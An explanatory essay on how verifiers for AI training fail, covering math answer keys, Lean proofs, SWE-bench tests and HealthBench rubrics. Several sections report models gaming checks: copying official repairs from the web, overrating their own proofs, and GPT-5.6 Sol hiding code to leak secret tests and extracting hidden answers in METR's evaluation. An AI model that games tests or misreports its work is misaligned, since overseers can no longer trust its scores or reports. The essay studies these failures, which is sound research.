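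The corrected version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June and addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. Some corrections changed the wording of a problem and others changed how Epoch evaluates the answer. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* notes that models' scores went up and their ranking stayed broadly the same. The old version had therefore probably been marking some correct answers wrong.

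FrontierMath is an extreme case because hardly anyone had worked through its answers, whereas thousands of people have worked through the official answers to a school competition. Still, experts had already vetted the problems, and only a later search with AI help revealed how many were faulty.

In training, a wrong answer in the key often just wastes a problem. If the answer is arbitrary, no attempt matches it and the model learns nothing from that problem. A wrong answer does more damage when it comes from a natural mistake by the problem's author, because training then rewards a model that makes the same mistake.

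### Making the formal statement match the meaning

Lean needs no answer key, but it can check a proof only against the statement someone typed. In the factorial problem, x has to be a whole number. If the person writing the code lets x be any real number, a one-symbol change, the proof only has to show that the expression has a square root, as every positive number does. Lean would correctly accept that proof, and the developer would reward the model for proving something trivial.

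Catching such a slip takes someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean. The risk is greater if the model being trained writes the statement as well as the proof, because it can raise its score by making the statement easier to prove. Other loopholes are simpler to close. For example, a Lean proof can contain the word `sorry` in place of a missing step, but a text search will find it. Quartz (2026) reported that `sorry` appeared zero times in the Lean proofs of ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026.

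OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, contained a larger mismatch. There is a million-dollar prize for settling whether the equations' solutions always stay well behaved. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can break down in finite time, and published a conventional paper and Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

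*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compares the written proof with the Lean code. The code often placed stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the corresponding written results did. The team concluded that the Lean check does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

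If Hansen is right, the mismatch would not have spoiled a training run. A developer who rewards the model for a Lean proof needs the formal statement to express the problem faithfully, but the reward doesn't depend on the accompanying paper. The mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the proof, since most will read the paper and trust it because of the code.

### Grading proofs in ordinary language

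Mathematicians mostly write proofs in sentences and symbols, not in Lean. Training a model on such proofs requires a verifier that can read them, and Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek built one.

They started with a scale of three scores:

- 1 for a complete proof with every step clearly justified
- 0.5 for a proof whose overall logic is sound but which has minor errors or leaves out details
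- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

A proof that cites a published result must also prove that result. The team gathered 17,503 mathematics contest problems, had an existing DeepSeek model attempt proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a random sample of the attempts.

The team then trained a language model as the verifier. It read a problem and a proof, listed any flaws and gave a score. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's. If the expert gave a proof 0.5, the verifier's reward was 1 if it also gave 0.5, and 0.5 if it gave 0 or 1.

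Under this reward, the verifier could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score while listing flaws that did not exist. The experts therefore scored a set of the verifier's critiques, and the team used those scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed flaws were real and justified the proof's score. The team multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so that a correct score with invented flaws could earn nothing. The average mark for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores remained as accurate. But the meta-verifier awarded those marks, so they are weaker evidence than marks from an independent expert.

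Next, the team trained a model to write proofs, using the verifier's score as its reward. When asked to assess its own work, this model tended to declare its proofs correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. The team then made self-assessment part of the task, basing 76 percent of the reward on the proof and 24 percent on the accuracy of the model's assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it gives the proof a 0 and describes its flaws accurately, but nothing if it gives the proof a 1.

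As the proofs improved, the remaining errors became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and the team used this to automate the labelling. They ran the verifier several times on each new proof and took a vote of the meta-verifier's judgements on whether each reported flaw was real. If enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no critique found a real flaw, the proof received a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgement, but they give no rate of agreement.

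For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, produced 64 critiques of each, and used the critiques to write better versions. It repeated this up to 16 times or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts then marked the best proofs:

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
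| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points; the best human scored 90 |

These marks are better evidence than the team's comparison with rival models on 91 easier problems, because DeepSeek's own verifier scored that comparison and only DeepSeek's model had trained against it. In the competitions, the model usually identified the real flaws in its proofs that fell short, so it was not simply learning to write bad proofs that its verifier would pass. The verifier seems to have remained reliable under training, at least on problems of this kind.

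The scale gives very little guidance on how to tell a minor error from a fatal one. The verifier learned the distinction from examples the experts had scored, just as the soybean program learned from pathologists' diagnoses. This probably worked as well as it did because trained mathematicians agree closely on whether a step follows from the one before.

Research-level proofs take even experts a long time to check. In First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, leading specialists set ten problems from their own fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten and acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Asking another model does not settle whether a proof is correct. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says she asked ChatGPT about one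 of OpenAI's prominent new results and was told it was "a serious hallucination". Without a formal proof or a specialist's reading, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT had caught a real error or rejected a correct proof.

### 722 manuscripts, some with Lean proofs

The result Lee asked about came from a collection of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. An unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. An average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 percent of the main results came with Lean proofs, compared with all ten results in the August batch.

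A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, one contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on the same faulty construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim. The commentator thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs. Lean would have caught the error, because it rejects a proof when a wrong sign makes a step invalid.

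A result without a Lean proof may still be correct, and OpenAI has promised to add more proofs as it obtains them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. But he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the results without Lean proofs, which are the majority, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Someone has to check those manuscripts by reading them, and few people can. Lee's colleague, a senior mathematician, could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

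People must also read the Lean-checked results, though this takes less work. They have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper and judge whether the theorem is new or worth having, which Lean cannot determine. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked through thirty of the manuscripts in his field and considered seven of them notable, of which only one had a Lean proof.

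Later in October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI has not published it. According to the Hindustan Times article, a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it and wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. A Lean proof could spare the committee checking most of those pages line by line, but the committee would still have to decide whether the Lean proof's definitions capture what physicists and mathematicians mean when they ask whether the theory exists.

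## Test suites as verifiers of software repairs

Programmers were writing verifiers for their own use, in the form of tests, long before anyone trained a language model. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and compares the result with what the programmer expects. A large project may have thousands of them. A developer who wants to train a model to repair software can reuse these tests instead of writing new verifiers. But programmers usually write a test to check a particular change they made, and a model may repair the same bug differently.

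### How a bug report becomes a task

The best-known tasks of this kind come from *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They kept those that the project's maintainers had merged into the code, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each repair and dropped any case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

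The model receives the bug report and the code, on average 438,000 lines, as it was before the human repair. It submits a patch (a set of edits). The verifier then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first group failed before the human repair and must now pass, which indicates that the bug is gone. Tests in the second group, a median of 51 per task, passed before the human repair and must still pass, which indicates that the patch has not broken anything else. The patch fails if any test fails.

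Nobody had to interview the programmers, and most of the work can be automated. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a group of language-model agents that set up the software each project needs to run. The agents produced 269 valid tasks from 671 issues, at an average of 4.5 cents per task. A commissioned task costs hundreds of dollars or more.

SWE-bench is a benchmark for finished models, but developers build training tasks in the same way. Barber and Denain describe the market for those tasks as largely closed to outsiders, so public benchmarks are the best available evidence of how well such test suites work.

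### Correct repairs that fail

By 2024, OpenAI knew that some SWE-bench tests rejected correct repairs. It had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as a cleaner set called SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI was confident that only 5 to 10 percent of those 500 were flawed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a much worse figure. It concluded that at least 82 of the 138 problems it examined (59.4 percent) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. In February 2026 the best models were solving about 80 percent of the set and improving slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. It chose the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one,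 and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair doesn't need. In one of these problems, pylint, a tool for checking Python code, draws diagrams that leave out the types programmers have declared for their variables. The human repair added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but that name doesn't appear in the bug report. A model can correct the diagrams perfectly and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

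In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered behaviour that the task description did not include. For example, one pull request to the algebra program sympy fixed three bugs. The task description includes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

At least 16 percent of the full 500 problems are faulty, since OpenAI found 82 faulty ones and did not audit the other 362. The 59.4 percent rate does not apply to the full set, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and unfair tests are more common among those. Problems chosen this way also provide little evidence about wrong repairs that pass.

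OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection with 731 public tasks. In July 2026 it audited that collection too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher, who made the final decision, found 200 tasks broken (27.4 percent of the 731). In the second, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent are broken overall. Neither review covered tasks that the filter did not flag.

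OpenAI conducted both audits and sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has a motive to blame the benchmarks when its scores stop rising. Still, the examples it published come from public code that anyone can inspect, and another company found similar problems. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, and used a language model to judge the patches. According to that model, the tests rejected correct repairs 24 percent of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5 percent of the time. These rates are rough, because Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark and its judge could also be wrong.

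A test that requires an unstated detail can reward a model for remembering the project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web toolkit Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model that reasoned well from the description alone would probably have failed. Training on this task would reinforce the model's memory of Django more than its skill at repairing code.

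### Wrong repairs that pass

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for the opposite error, faulty patches that pass the tests. They collected 11,041 patches by 30 leading coding systems that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, then used a language model to strengthen those tests. The model first wrote tests for the parts of the code that each human repair affected. It then wrote deliberately faulty versions of the repair that could still pass, and more tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8 percent. The top system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and it dropped to fifth place.

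In one Django task, the model had to change how Django hands a database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, so the human-written repair converts the password to text first. The project's test uses the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and passed, though they would fail for a password stored as a number.

Yu and colleagues count those 25 patches as wrong. But the bug report, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so OpenAI's auditors might have said that the new test checks for something the task didn't specify. Whether the old test is too weak or the new one too strict depends on what a competent programmer should have understood from the report. Most of the rejections seem clearer than these. The team examined 100 rejected patches by hand and classed 47 as having faulty logic and 35 as incomplete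 repairs.

Running more of a project's existing tests would not catch every such error. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that some patches pass all the developers' tests but are still incorrect. It attributes 36.4 percent of the certainly incorrect patches to faulty extra changes to the program's behavior.

### How false passes add up in training

The effect of a false pass depends on how often the model really succeeds. Suppose a model truly succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, and the verifier accepts a share *a* of the failures and rejects a share *r* of the successes. The share of rewarded attempts that are wrong is then

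a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + (1 − r)p].

The first row of the table is the earlier example of a verifier that accepts every success and 1 percent of failures. The other two rows use the error rates that Datacurve reported for SWE-bench Pro and for its own benchmark, DeepSWE. These rates are taken to be the share of wrong patches accepted and the share of correct patches rejected, which is the natural reading, though VentureBeat's wording leaves some doubt.

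| Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Wrong share of rewards if 2% truly succeed | Wrong share if 50% truly succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 33% | 1% |
| 8.5% | 24% | 85% | 10% |
| 0.3% | 1.1% | 13% | 0.3% |

A verifier that works acceptably on easy tasks can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones. Developers can't avoid the problem by training only on easy tasks, because a model learns little from a task it nearly always solves. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time.

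The effect of training depends on whether the wrong attempts have anything in common. In the first row, 2 percent of attempts are real repairs and roughly 1 percent are false passes, and both earn the same reward. If training made every rewarded approach more common by the same factor, the model would eventually score 100 percent, with about 67 percent real repairs and 33 percent false ones. The score would not show that any of the repairs were false.

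False passes probably do less damage if they are unrelated flukes, because training then has no single habit to strengthen. A trick that works on many tasks is worse, because each success reinforces it. A correct repair to pylint teaches a model only a little about repairing Django, but a way of finding the official answer may work on both.

### Looking up the official repair

SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that somebody has already fixed, so an official answer exists. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues found that most models did about as well on tasks from before that year as on later ones, and concluded that models were unlikely to "cheat" by reproducing a newer version of the project. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved only 1.96 percent of the tasks.

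More capable models have more ways to find an existing repair instead of working one out. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, reviewed attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. In 57 percent of them, the model found the merged repair or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9 percent, it copied the repair from the project's later history, which was included with the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied from these histories.

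The tests correctly pass the copied patch in such cases, because it fixes the bug, and a user who wanted working software might be pleased with it. Copying is still reward hacking, because the task was meant to practise or measure the skill of making a repair, and the verifier scores only the finished code. Mathematicians have the same difficulty when bad reasoning leads to a correct answer.

Cursor also tried blocking the history and restricting web access. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, relays Cursor's finding that the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, although 63 percent of its earlier successes had involved retrieving the repair. If both figures are right, the model could have fixed roughly three-quarters of those bugs by itself, but it looked up the answer anyway, perhaps because that was easier. Cursor sells a competing model, but reported a similar drop for that one.

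### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the main issue was how to score attempts in which the model cheated. METR measures a model by its 50 percent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

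METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the testing environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

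| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, which might have solved the task without cheating. Excluding these attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the general trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

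OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, under a confidentiality agreement. METR says that it did not change any conclusions as a result.

A training run that relied on the verifier alone would give each of these attempts full reward, as in the last row of the table. To avoid this, someone must define cheating and find it in the record of each attempt. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. A developer may have to tell a model not to break into the answer file and enforce that rule, although a human programmer sitting an exam wouldn't need to be told.

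### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers look for more in a patch than whether it passes the tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with reviewers' judgments on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average to resolve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38 percent of its attempts, excluding runs in which it found the human repair online. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

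Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, and only one of those got the central function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting or typing conventions. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing patch up to standard, about a third of the time the whole job had taken. The sample is very small, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

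In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five AI models. All but 31 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before, and were not told which patches came from people. They accepted 68 percent of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would then score 100 percent. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches.

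How many of these were false passes depends on what the developer wants. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, so they were false passes by any standard. Others worked but were verbose or did not follow the project's style, and passing them was correct if the developer only wanted the bug fixed. METR also notes that the models had one attempt each, while a human programmer normally revises a patch after comments, and that better prompting might remove many of the objections.

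The maintainers also reviewed the 31 failed patches, for 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, in which most of the difficult problems had unfair tests. Part of the explanation may be that METR applied a stricter standard, asking whether a maintainer would merge a repair rather than whether it worked, as OpenAI did. The sample of failed patches is also small, and OpenAI had selected the problems most likely to be unfair.

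The 68 percent is a sign of how hard the standard is to define. Maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches their own projects had accepted. They rated the human patches 90 percent of the way to mergeable on average, so they mostly disagreed about finishing touches. Some of the disagreement may have come from reviewing old code without the usual automatic checks. But a developer who wanted a verifier for "would be merged" would still have to choose whose opinion to follow.

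### Finding and repairing the faults

Defenders of verifiers can reply that people found all these faults because they could read and run the tests. Engineers can add the missing function name to the pylint task, remove the two extra bugs from the sympy tests, and delete the project's later history. Each correction applies to every future attempt. Engineers building expert systems had nothing to inspect when a specialist could not say what rule they were following.

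Good evidence supports this reply. OpenAI thinks flaws are easier to find than they were a short time ago, because models can now examine tests, patches and failed attempts in bulk. Yu and colleagues spent only $4.98 for each problem whose tests they strengthened. Tests written for the purpose may avoid many of the faults. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as having 113 tasks written from scratch, with verifiers that check what a program does rather than how it is written. Its reported error rates of 0.3 and 1.1 percent are far below those of SWE-bench Pro, although both pairs of figures come from Datacurve.

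Strengthening tests can introduce new faults, however. Yu and colleagues inspected their strengthened tests for all 500 problems and found that 53 sets required details specific to the human repair, the same fault as in the pylint task. Their method included a step to prevent this, but they still had to correct the 53 sets by hand. The method also needs a correct human repair to start from.

Inspection can also take many hours and still miss serious faults. In OpenAI's three rounds of review, engineers made at least 7,300 assessments (three for each of 1,699 problems, six for each of 138 and five for each of 286). At ten minutes each, which is probably too low for unfamiliar code, these would take over 1,200 hours, compared with less than 50 for PUFF's physician. The comparison is loose because the engineers covered many projects rather than one diagnosis. The first round was meant to remove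 unfair tests, but at least 82 problems with serious faults got through it.

PUFF's engineers could also inspect and repair what their expert had stated, and they did so case by case. They had trouble with what he had not yet stated, and test suites have similar gaps. Nobody wrote down whether Django should accept numeric passwords, or that a model must not look up the answer. Deciding whether one patch is acceptable is much easier than listing in advance everything that would make a patch unacceptable. With verifiers, engineers have the advantage that they can settle such questions as they come up in a model's attempts, and a model in training produces thousands of attempts.

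This works only if somebody looks at the right attempts. An unfair test tends to draw attention because strong models keep failing a task that appears solvable, which is how OpenAI came to its 138 problems. To find a false pass, somebody has to check work that already scored full marks. OpenAI's engineers and its agents also disagreed most about tests that let incomplete repairs through. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1 percent.

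Many of the maintainers' objections would remain even if every test were correct, because ordinary tests cannot measure whether documentation is clear or code is easy to read. METR suggested in 2025 that language models might score these qualities to provide a reward, but left open how well that would work.

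## Physician-written rubrics for medical advice

Advice to a patient has no answer key or test suite, so developers who want to score it have to ask doctors to write down what a good answer contains. OpenAI did this for HealthBench, a benchmark it released in May 2025, and developers have since trained models on similar rubrics.

### How OpenAI built HealthBench

HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations, some with patients and some with health professionals. Some are synthetic, and others come from people probing models for weaknesses. Each ends with a user message, and the model being tested writes the next reply. According to the industry site HLTH (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties worked on the benchmark.

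Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. Each criterion describes one thing an answer might do and is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on how important the physician thought it was. Errors and dangerous advice lose points. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such criteria atomic, because the evaluator decides only whether an answer meets the criterion, not how well. The median rubric has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). The whole benchmark has 48,562 different criteria, an average of 185 per physician, compared with the 55 rules that PUFF's physiologist supplied.

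Only a small subset of the criteria was confirmed by several physicians. BiopharmaTrend's *OpenAI introduces open benchmark to assess AI performance in realistic healthcare scenarios* lists this subset as a separate version called HealthBench Consensus. Its 34 criteria are general enough to apply across thousands of conversations, and cover matters such as when to refer someone to emergency care and when to ask for more information.

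### Scoring an answer

Suppose a user writes that his father has had crushing chest pain for half an hour, and asks whether to drive him to hospital. The model replies that this could be a heart attack and that he should call an ambulance now. It adds that if the pain stops before the ambulance arrives, he can cancel it and take his father to his own doctor tomorrow. A short rubric for this conversation might look like this:

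| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +9 | Yes |
| Tells the user not to drive his father to hospital | +6 | No |
| Mentions aspirin and who should not take it | +5 | No |
| Explains that this may be a heart attack | +4 | Yes |
| Says that urgent care is unnecessary if the pain stops | −8 | Yes |

A model judge, which for HealthBench was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is then

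(points of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points) = (9 + 4 − 8) / (9 + 6 + 5 + 4) = 5/24 = 0.21.

Without the dangerous last sentence, the same answer would score 13/24, or 0.54. A model's overall result is its average score over all conversations, or 0 if that average is negative.

Physicians themselves score poorly on such rubrics. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors who wrote answers without AI help scored lowest in OpenAI's comparison on HealthBench. For ClinConsensus, a Chinese benchmark with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria per case, Zheng and colleagues asked physicians from leading hospitals to answer 285 of the cases, and other physicians judged that the answers met 34 percent of the criteria. The cases were hard, since the team had discarded any on which AI models scored above 50 percent.

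The low scores could mean that physicians can write down standards that they and their colleagues do not meet when answering questions, which would be encouraging for verifiers. They could also mean that good short answers lose points, because physicians have time to list everything worth mentioning in a rubric but choose what matters most when answering a patient. HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI benchmark with 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions, adjusts scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains.

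### How often physicians agree

OpenAI had physicians apply the 34 consensus criteria to models' answers to find out whether different doctors interpret the criteria the same way. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts, which 186 physicians gave on 29,511 items. Each item paired one answer with one criterion, and two physicians judged nearly every item. They disagreed on 22.5 percent of the items.

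Several physicians had already confirmed these criteria, so physicians might disagree more about the rest. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this, using 79 HealthBench conversations and their full rubrics, adapted for use in Japan. Pairs of physicians independently judged one answer to each conversation. The two physicians agreed on 75.6 percent of the criteria, almost the same as in OpenAI's data. Their overall scores for the same answer, calculated from these verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.235 on average, which could easily reverse the order of two decent answers.

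Harsh or careless physicians explain little of this disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity accounted for 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Bad criteria don't explain much either, since the criterion accounted for at most 6.9 percent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Most of the disagreement came from how a particular criterion applied to a particular answer, or from chance. No physician judged the same item twice, so the data don't show how much was chance.

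Missing information was the only cause of disagreement that a developer could address. Physicians disagreed on 28.0 percent of items where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. Where the conversation was clear but the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4 percent, about the same as where there was no uncertainty (13.2 percent). More complete conversations might help, though this factor explained only about 3 percent of the variation. Doctors also disagree without rubrics. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3 percent concordance.

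### The judge's agreement and its ceiling

Raw agreement overstates how well a lenient judge performs. Physicians marked 77 percent of the items as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would match 77 percent of their verdicts. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, therefore reports a judge's accuracy separately for criteria that physicians marked as met and for those they marked as not met.

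Most of the research uses macro F1 for the same reason. For each verdict, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how often it gives that verdict when the physicians did. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The judge that always answers "met" would score 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", an average of 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme, which supports OpenAI's claim that its judge agrees with physicians about as well as they agree among themselves.

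Borgohain and Mariathas argue that disagreement among physicians limits how well any judge can perform. A rough calculation suggests that even the best possible judge would match an individual physician on only about 89 percent of items. Two physicians agree on 77.5 percent of items, and the judge could match both of them on those. On the remaining 22.5 percent, any verdict matches only one of the two, so the judge would match an individual physician half the time.

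This ceiling does not explain all of GPT-4.1's errors, however. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested five recent model judges on 1,000 HealthBench items and left out those on which the physicians were evenly split. The judges' majority verdict still had a macro F1 below 0.70 under every version of the criteria. The judges ran at low reasoning settings, and more reasoning might have helped, but physicians' disagreement cannot explain mistakes on items where physicians mostly agreed.

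An automated judge can also agree with a panel of physicians more closely than a single physician does. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader had a macro F1 of 0.930 against the majority verdict of three physicians, while individual physicians averaged 0.904, each compared with the other two. Hisada and colleagues had physicians and other team members settle every disagreement. The best judge scored 0.851 against the settled verdicts, compared with 0.756 between the original pairs of physicians. Settled verdicts contain fewer mistakes, which makes them easier to match. The 89 percent is therefore a limit only on agreement with individual physicians. A developer can exceed it by paying for a panel, but where good physicians remain divided, the verifier can agree with only some of them.

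### A criterion compared with a rule

PUFF's rules had to be complete, because the program that applied them could not supply anything the physiologist had left out. The criterion "tells the user to call an ambulance now" would have been useless to that program, because it doesn't list the many ways to give this advice or mention that "ring 999" means the same thing in Britain. A physician can leave this out because the judge is a language model that learned it in earlier training. The physician has to spell out only what the judge would otherwise get wrong. This saves a lot of work, and is probably the best reason to think that writing rubrics is easier than writing rules was.

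The Japanese adaptation shows roughly how much a model can contribute. Hisada and colleagues had GPT-5.5 search Japanese medical sources and draft a local version of every criterion. Specialists accepted the draft for 80.7 percent of the criteria, kept the plain translation for most of the others, and rewrote 4.4 percent from scratch. Two other physicians then approved 93.6 percent of the results without changes. But physicians who start from a draft may accept wording they would not have chosen, and these physicians had existing HealthBench criteria to build on. They also had to do some work themselves, such as changing weights, splitting criteria that combined two requirements, and removing redundant ones.

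### Where the judge's reading differs

The judge has to decide whatever the physician leaves unsaid, and may decide differently than the physician would. In the chest-pain example, the answer tells the user to call an ambulance but does not explicitly tell him not to drive. A physician might think the first instruction covers the second. If the judge grades it that way, the answer gets another 6 points and scores 11/24, or 0.46, instead of 0.21.

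Hisada and colleagues found a real case of this in a HealthBench conversation about acute chest pain. The conversation came from Brazil, and its rubric asked for Brazilian emergency numbers. They translated both into Japanese and collected 54 answers from 18 models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, advised calling 119, the Japanese number for an ambulance. The translated rubric still asked for the Brazilian numbers, and none of the 54 answers earned the 9 points for the emergency call. When the criterion gave the Japanese number instead, 48 did, and Claude's total for one answer rose from 0.51 to 0.84. The judge, another recent language model, could probably have recognised 119 as the local equivalent, but it applied the criterion as written. The rubric's original author had no reason to add "or the local number", since the conversation was Brazilian.

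The other six answers recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving a phone number. A Japanese adult knows the number, so a physician might well accept "call an ambulance". The criterion did not specify whether that was enough, so the judge decided.

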